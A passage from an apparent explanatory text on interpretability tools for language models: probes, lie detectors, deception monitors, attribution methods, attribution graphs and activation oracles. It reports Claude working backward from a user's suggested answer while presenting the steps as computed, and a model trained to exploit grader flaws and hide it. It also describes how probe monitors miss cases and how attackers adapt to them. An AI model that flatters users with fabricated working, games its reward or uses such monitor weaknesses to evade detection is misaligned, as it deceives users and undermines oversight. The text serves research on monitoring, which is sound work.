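If Dallas appears in both the training and the test questions, the probe can pass by recognising the word "Dallas". Testing it on Texas cities left out of training prevents this, but all the Texas questions still have the same answer, so the probe might be detecting "Austin" rather than Texas. The inspector therefore also needs questions with other answers, such as ones about the state's governor or largest city.

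*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows how much a probe's score depends on the test. The researchers copied activations from chains of thought on 25 tasks, one token's vector at a time, into runs where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted which vectors would lead to the right answer. Because vectors from the same chain resemble each other, the researchers kept all of a question's vectors together in either the training set or the test set.

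Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks that needed a different type.

### Choosing the layer, the token and the kind of probe

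Inspectors usually try many layers and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this layer is often near the middle of the network. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of layer, token and variable. When so many probes are compared, chance will slightly inflate the best one's score, so that probe needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose it.

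The last token is a common place to probe because attention can bring it information from all earlier tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues used the marker that ends the model's turn, which is the same in every conversation and has little meaning of its own. Another option is to score every token and combine the scores, but this can fail when the text length changes.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The simplest of these probes averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 20 suspicious tokens that score 10 each, all its other tokens score -1, and the probe flags averages above zero. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is 1.2 and the probe flags it. If it has 10,000 tokens, the average is about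 -0.98 and the probe doesn't flag it. Probes that used the highest score, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, worked better on long prompts.

A probe can be linear or a small neural network. The neural network can recover some features that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn more of the task by itself, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

### When the probe does the work

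Activations usually contain enough information to identify the input, so a flexible probe can learn a task from them even if the model never did that task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have represented these made-up labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word.

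A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 80% on random labels has a selectivity of only 10 points, so memorisation could account for most of its accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A network with 10 hidden units was almost as accurate and had a selectivity of 16.6 points. Selectivity also affected the choice of layer, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second.

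*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in a control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language doesn't. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A result scores worse on this measure if the probe is complicated or needs a lot of training data.

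Random labels are a useful check only when the same words appear in training and testing. An inspector who tests the Texas probe on cities that were not in its training data has already ruled out that it memorised city names, but the probe could still be detecting "Austin".

### Readable but not used

A probe can correctly read information that plays no part in the model's answer. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that asked for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model never wrote the country's name.

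From layer 12 on, Merin could read the country from the activations at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing that token's whole vector with one from a prompt about a city in another country didn't change the answer, at least up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's token, in layers 4 to 12, made the model name the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

A probe can also read a result the model never calculated. If the activations contain two digits from the question, a and b, the probe can partly predict a + b by combining them itself. Merin therefore compares each probe with one given only the digits. A further check uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether they call for addition or subtraction. If the model did the calculation, the value the probe reads should change from a + b to a - b.

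A probe may fail to find information that the activations contain. Merin used varied word problems and tried to read one digit of a number in each problem from the activations at its last token. Ordinary probes got 12% to 27% right, when guessing would get 10%. Even with about 45,000 training questions, none exceeded 52%. Merin then made ten copies of each problem that differed only in that digit, and trained a probe on how the activations differed between copies. This probe averaged at least 79% in each of the four models. The digit affected the activations, but its effect was small compared with that of the other differences between problems.

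### Do models work through steps they don't write?

These difficulties are relevant to a result in *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning* (Yu, 2024). Yu gave the 80-layer model Qwen2.5-72B problems such as E = 8, D = E - 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B - 1, and made it give the value of A immediately. It got 85% of the three-step problems and 54% of the five-step problems right.

Yu then trained probes to read each variable from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the later layers, the probes could read E, which the problem states outright, and A, the answer. They could partly read D, but hardly B or C. Yu concluded that the model got from problem to answer by memory and intuition rather than by working through the steps. Reversing the order of the equations cut the model's accuracy on five-step problems to 14%, though it solved all of them when it could write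 out its working.

A later version of the paper, titled *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, makes a narrower claim. Yu still found little sign of intermediate steps when a prompt told the model to skip them, but a model trained to leave out the steps did calculate the intermediate values.

Lin and colleagues trained a small model on problems with the equations in order. This model did work step by step, and it finished computing each result at the end of the equation that defined it. When the researchers prevented tokens from reading anything before their own equation, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could also read the previous equation. Yu probed only the end of the prompt, so those probes could have missed values that the model stored earlier in the prompt. Merin's probes had trouble with copied digits, but this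 is a weaker objection to Yu's result. Yu's problems all had the same format, and ordinary probes read copied digits almost perfectly on prompts that differed only in their numbers.

Kudo and colleagues probed every token while Qwen2.5-7B answered two-step problems directly. The model got 77.8% right, and the best probe read the intermediate value with 69.1% accuracy before the answer. Merin repeated the experiment, then replaced the activations at all five tokens between the equation for that value and the token just before the answer. If the model had been carrying the intermediate value forward through those tokens, its answer should have changed in a predictable way. The answer changed as predicted in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with about 90% when Merin replaced the activations at the original numbers. In a variation of the test, it changed as predicted in 8% of cases, so the model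 may carry something forward weakly.

For arithmetic, this is close to Yu's original claim, but the same small model did identify the country before naming its capital. Whether a model takes an unwritten step therefore depends on the task and the training. These models date from 2024. Pan and colleagues also cite a study that probed attention patterns in GPT-2 and LLaMA and found that lower layers picked out the relevant statements and higher layers did the reasoning.

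### Probes that learn something else

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what the inspector wants to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with lie detectors from earlier research. They asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. The model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as "a staunch conspiracy theorist".

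Most of the probes could distinguish the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the conspiracy theorist's instructions. In another test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong reply, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUROC of five probes.

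| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

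A score near zero means that the probe usually rated the wrong reply as more truthful than the right one. The first four probes did this when the wrong reply was the obedient one, so they had apparently learned in part to detect whether the model was following instructions. The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, was trained on data that included cases where following instructions meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the formatting test is no surprise. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because it had not trained on those characters.

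Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on the one with the characters. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, though some of those answers could reasonably count as acting.

Superposition can also make probes fail on new data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that a linear probe can work for the combinations of features in its training data and fail for new combinations. This could happen in the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, because adding one feature changed the reading for another.

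### How many alarms are real

As with METR's monitor, most of a probe's alarms will be false if the behaviour it detects is rare enough. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

Actual probes can do much worse at such a low false-alarm rate, even with an excellent AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the falsified runs when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when set to flag 1%. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one in 18% of honest 20-turn runs. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work, so it couldn't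 detect anything that Gemini had left out of the transcript.

The results in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) are weaker still. Five probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on deception data unlike their training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 2% and 8% of deceptive cases.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the invented example, suppose a slower monitor reviews every alarm, with the same error rates as the first monitor but mistakes that are independent of it. About 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Monitors' mistakes are rarely independent, though, because a reply that looks deceptive to one may well look deceptive to another.

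Kramár and colleagues combined two monitors in a similar way. Their probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, but Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

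### Looking for what nobody labelled

A probe detects only the property that someone labelled. If an inspector trains one probe for deception and another for awareness of being tested, both can miss some other consideration that the model is acting on and nobody thought of. Sparse autoencoders might help because they find features without labels. A person or another model can then describe what each feature responds to.

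Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these features also make better probes. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks. The autoencoder probes used up to 128 features, chosen because they differed most between the two answers. For each task, the researchers then selected whichever of several methods did best on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Autoencoder probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them made the average result on test data slightly worse.

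The autoencoder probes didn't help when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong. On inputs unlike the training data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. An inspector who has a specific question and labelled examples should therefore start with the ordinary probe.

The study provides less evidence about finding unexpected things, since every task came with labels. The descriptions did help explain some failures. For example, a probe for mentions of a living room relied on eight features, one of which responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another model rated most relevant raised the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 0.024.

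## Tracing an answer back to its causes

A probe can find "Texas" in a model's activations, but it can't show that this is why the model answered "Austin". Researchers look for causes using attribution, which assigns shares of an output to whatever produced it, such as words in the question, parts of the network, or sentences the model wrote before answering.

### Attribution to the input

The simplest measure is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan explain why the gradient can miss an input's contribution. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. So x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

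Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, i picks out one input number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the average. The shares add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

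Now take f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (2, 3), with a baseline of zero. Partway along the line, the inputs are 2α and 3α. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages 1.5, and 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, and 3 × 1 = 3. Other methods give different answers:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
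| Output lost when the input becomes zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. None of the computation is hidden, since we know exactly how this function works. The gradient measures how a tiny change to x₁ would affect the output, and removal measures how the output would change without x₁. Removing either input reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the removal scores add up to 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients divide the 6 between the two inputs.

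Different methods can divide the same total differently among the inputs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure each input's average effect when the inputs are added one at a time in every possible order. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

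For a language model, the input numbers are the token vectors, and adding up the shares within each vector gives that token's score. In the Dallas question, "Dallas" and "capital" would presumably score highly. Texas can't get a score, because it isn't in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside. This is sensible for explaining a network's behaviour, but it means that their method can't distinguish a network that uses Texas as an intermediate step from one that has memorised a direct link to the answer, if the two always give the same answers.

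### Maps that ignore the network

Researchers developed many of these methods for image classifiers, where the scores form a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the randomization destroys that learning.

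Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without a trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, because the method multiplies by the input image, which contains the bird. But the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the top layers changed. A correlation that took account of signs showed that the map wasn't a real explanation, though someone looking at it could easily have taken it for one.

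Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what makes an image a zero, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

Later researchers adopted these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated them and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists both checks as ways to evaluate a method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used random weights to test a new kind of image model. Passing the checks doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

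### What attribution can't tell a user

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can predict this no better than random guessing.

A positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. Suppose a loan model has only one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the applicant's input of 2. Completeness requires the input's attribution to equal the difference in output, 1 − 0 = 1. In one such model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, it rises to 2 when the input is 1, then falls back to 1. Both models give the input an attribution of +1, but a slightly higher input would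 help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, as long as the models can be about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

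A proof that bad cases exist doesn't show how common they are, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other methods that depend only on the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

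They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by changing the input and running the model again. This can take many runs. If there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to a small change in any of ten pixels, without false alarms. Testing a language model can take far fewer runs, since an inspector often needs to change only one word. Attribution scores may still help in deciding which words to try first.

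### Swapping activations between runs

The same approach works inside the network. Activation patching, which several experiments in earlier sections used, changes an internal value and reruns the rest of the model. For the Dallas question, it would go like this:

1. Run the model on the question about Dallas and save all its activations. It answers "Austin".
2. Run it on the same question about Oakland, which should have the same number of tokens. It answers "Sacramento".
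3. Run the Dallas question again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation vector with the one saved from the Oakland run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from Austin toward Sacramento, and repeat for other layers and tokens.

Suppose Austin scores 4 points above Sacramento in the Dallas run and 4 points below it in the Oakland run. If a patch to the Dallas run leaves Austin 2 points below Sacramento, it has moved the gap between them by 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the way to the Oakland result.

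Unlike a probe, patching tests whether the model uses the information, as it did in Merin's experiments with capital cities. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

Testing every layer and token of a 12-token question in a 96-layer model takes 1,152 patched runs. The results show where the difference between Dallas and Oakland affects the answer. They don't show what the model represents there, since the copied vector contains everything the model has computed about Oakland at that point, including its name and state. To find out whether California is what matters, the inspector has to replace only the part of the vector that represents California.

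### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to split activation vectors into features. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list of readings h, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each reading by that feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … )

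The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large readings, and λ sets how much that matters.

The earlier example of three features A, B and C, 120 degrees apart in a vector of two numbers, shows why the penalty is necessary. The vector (1, 0) is feature A alone, but because the three directions add up to zero, 2A + B + C gives the same vector. Without the penalty, both descriptions would score equally well in training. With it, the readings (1, 0, 0) add a penalty of λ and the readings (2, 1, 1) add 4λ, so training favours the simpler description. This works only to the extent that the model's own features are sparse.

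After training, researchers look at the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". They can then patch single features from one run into another.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein applied this to chain of thought in two old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave each model school mathematics problems with and without three worked solutions in front. They converted the activations at the last token in layer 2 to features, and copied some of the features from the run with worked solutions into the run without. Then they measured how much the log-probability of the right answer changed.

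In the larger model, copying just two features could raise the log probability of the right answer by more than 3.2. If these are natural logarithms, the right answer became about 25 times as likely, but the model would still almost never give it if its probability rose from, say, 0.01% to 0.25%. In the smaller model, copying features usually didn't help and often made things worse.

In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. An inspector who examines only the features that changed most could therefore miss much of that information.

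The study provides limited evidence about written reasoning itself. Only one of the two prompts contained worked solutions, so the copied features may partly reflect that difference. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other, so the swap makes sense only if a single autoencoder encoded both runs. The researchers didn't trace the effects from one step of a solution to the next.

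### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one point. To follow a computation, researchers also need to know how features at one layer produce features at the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses transcoders for this. A transcoder imitates a multilayer perceptron in the network by predicting its output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. In the paper's version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

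The researchers replace all the model's multilayer perceptrons with these features to get a substitute model that is easier to read. On a test that left out the easiest predictions, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. To study a particular prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the two models at every layer and token, so that the substitute's activations and output match the original's exactly. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from each earlier one, fixed at their values from the original run.

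With attention held fixed, the direct effects of features on each other add up. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. If a "capital" feature contributes 1 and the error terms contribute 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.5, and "Texas" accounts for two-thirds of it. This avoids some of the trouble of dividing up the product f = x₁ × x₂, but the researchers get a sum only by fixing the parts of the network that multiply.

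An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, from the input tokens to the answer. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the least influential points leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so the last step is to test the graph on the original model by turning features up or down. Ameisen and colleagues ranked how strongly features influenced one another in the graph and compared this with a ranking of the effects of removing those features from the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

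### Dallas, addition and a suggested answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Their substitute model had 30 million features.

In the graph for the Dallas question, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then made a targeted replacement that patching a whole vector couldn't provide, suppressing the Texas features and switching on the California features they had found with a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

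The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so in this case the model used both two-step reasoning and a memorised link.

The second case is 36 + 59, which the model adds along separate paths. On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the path for the rough size, other features led to one for sums near 92. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, getting the tens digit right and the last digit wrong.

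The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation where the model said it had carried the one. They found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through training that only rewarded correct predictions.

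In the third case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps, gave the cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

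The researchers then changed the answer the user suggested, and the model changed its steps to reach the new one. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could compute, the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The tests with planted hints described earlier can detect that a hint changed an answer, but the graph also showed which written step the model had adjusted and how.

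### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that they chose the published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small part of the mechanism. An experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

One reason tracing fails is that error terms contribute to later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one test, a user asked Claude for a program to steal passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals. Claude refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't see how Claude had recognised the request. Unusual prompts like this one are the most likely to cause this problem, because the transcoder trained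 on more ordinary text, and they are also the prompts a safety inspector most wants to understand.

Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude correctly chose (B). The graph traced this answer to a feature active just after option B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by directing attention to the right option. For the same reason, the graph of the cosine problem couldn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

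The graphs also include only active features, though a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these features, but has to think to look for them because the graph omits them.

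Finally, the substitute may get the same result as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the substitute and the original and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

The researchers used graphs to study a model with a hidden goal. Anthropic had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature that represented these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried. Suppressing it and several related features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. They write that a real audit would have a significant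 chance of missing the important computation, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

### Better graphs or simpler tools

Anthropic has since worked on several of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token. With about 100 active features per token, there are about 10,000 pairs for every two tokens and every attention head, so the graphs need even more pruning. Anthropic has also published work in its Transformer Circuits Thread on a new kind of transcoder and on AI agents that use interpretability tools to audit other models. Such agents could save some of the hours people now spend reading graphs.

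*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on tasks where success is easy to check. They should stop aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders added nothing to ordinary probes supports this approach.

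Lindsey and colleagues had already replied to this kind of argument. They agree that a probe is often enough to test an idea about a model, but think that coming up with the right idea is usually harder. Few people would have thought to look for a feature that adds 6 and 9 in a journal citation, and guessing how models work will get harder as they become more capable. Under either position, an inspector with a clear question should start with a probe or a changed input. The positions differ on how much effort to put into finding things that nobody has thought to ask about. That effort is hard to justify for routine inspections when the method succeeds on a quarter of prompts and takes hours for each.

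### Which written sentences mattered

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the chain of thought. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures how much each sentence matters by having the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning many times. It compares about 100 continuations that include the sentence with others in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. If 90% of the continuations with the sentence reach a certain answer, but only 30% of the others do, the sentence made a large difference.

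One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. The model's reasoning was heading for 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and check. After that sentence, most continuations reached 19.

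Across many problems, the most influential sentences tended to be plans and backtracking rather than calculations. This is partly due to how the method works. If someone removes "60 × 2 = 120" from the train problem in an earlier section, the model will probably just write it again, so the line gets a low score even though the answer depends on it. Lanham's editing tests, which stop the model from restoring a step, would give that line a high score. As with f = x₁ × x₂, the two methods disagree because they measure different things.

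Resampling also takes a lot of computing. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in a 200-sentence chain produces 20,000 continuations. If they average 2,500 tokens, analysing one answer takes 50 million tokens. But the inspector doesn't need access to the model's internals, as long as they can make the model continue from a chosen point. They also don't need to build a substitute model, because the text already contains much of what Anthropic's researchers had to construct.

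Written reasoning is already divided into sentences, and an inspector can treat each one as a step. To get comparable units from a network's computation, Anthropic had to train a transcoder with millions of features and then group features by hand. Sentences also come one at a time, and each can affect only what comes after it. Information inside the network moves in one direction too, but about 100 features are active at each token, they work in parallel, and their effects can skip layers.

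Anyone can also read what a sentence means, whereas researchers have to work out labels for features, and these labels are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve.

A sentence is also easier to test than a feature, because the model can supply a natural alternative. Researchers often have to push features far beyond their normal range to change an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the idea of an antonym with that of a synonym, they had to use six times the usual activation.

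The label on a sentence can still be wrong about where the sentence came from. In the cosine problem, the model wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated that value. Resampling could measure how much the final answer depended on that line, but someone reading the line would think the model had worked forward from the cosine.

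## Translating activations into sentences

Someone who reads an attribution graph has to work out what its features and arrows mean. Other methods turn activations directly into words. For the Dallas question, an inspector would like a sentence such as "the model has identified the state as Texas and is about to name its capital". The earliest of these methods prints one word at a time, and the newest writes several paragraphs about a single activation. Longer output gives the inspector more information, but it is more likely to include words that didn't come from the activation.

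### Borrowing the model's own output

A model's output layer normally uses the last layer's activation to score possible next tokens. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the output layer to an activation from the middle of the network. All layers add to the same residual stream, so the output layer can take a vector from any of them as input.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the output layer used the first as the score for "Texas" and the second as the score for "Austin". In an invented run on the Dallas question, the lens might print this:

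| After layer | Vector | Word with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | (1, 0) | Texas |
| 55 | (3, 1) | Texas |
| 75 | (2.5, 4) | Austin |
| 96 | (2, 6) | Austin |

"Texas" in the first two rows would be a sign of the unwritten step, though it might only be a candidate for the model's next word. The lens can also miss the step, because the output layer is fitted to the last layer's activations, and a middle layer may represent Texas along a direction that the output layer doesn't connect with the word.

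Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can produce whole phrases. The inspector saves an activation from one run and inserts it into a second run on a different prompt. The second prompt could be "France: a country in Europe. Mozart: an Austrian composer. X:", with the saved activation replacing the one at X. If the activation represents Texas, the model might continue with "a state in the southern US".

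Like a flexible probe, the second run can also add information that was not in the saved activation. If the activation represents only Dallas, the model might write "a city in Texas", although the first run never computed the state.

### Asking an activation questions

A model has no training in reading its own middle layers as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, provided that training. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under inspection that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Which state is the model thinking of?" At each placeholder, in an early layer, the software adds a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

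h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the software shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so the oracle receives v's direction but not its original length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a conversation in which the model had secret instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, it predicted the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, so nobody has to label them.

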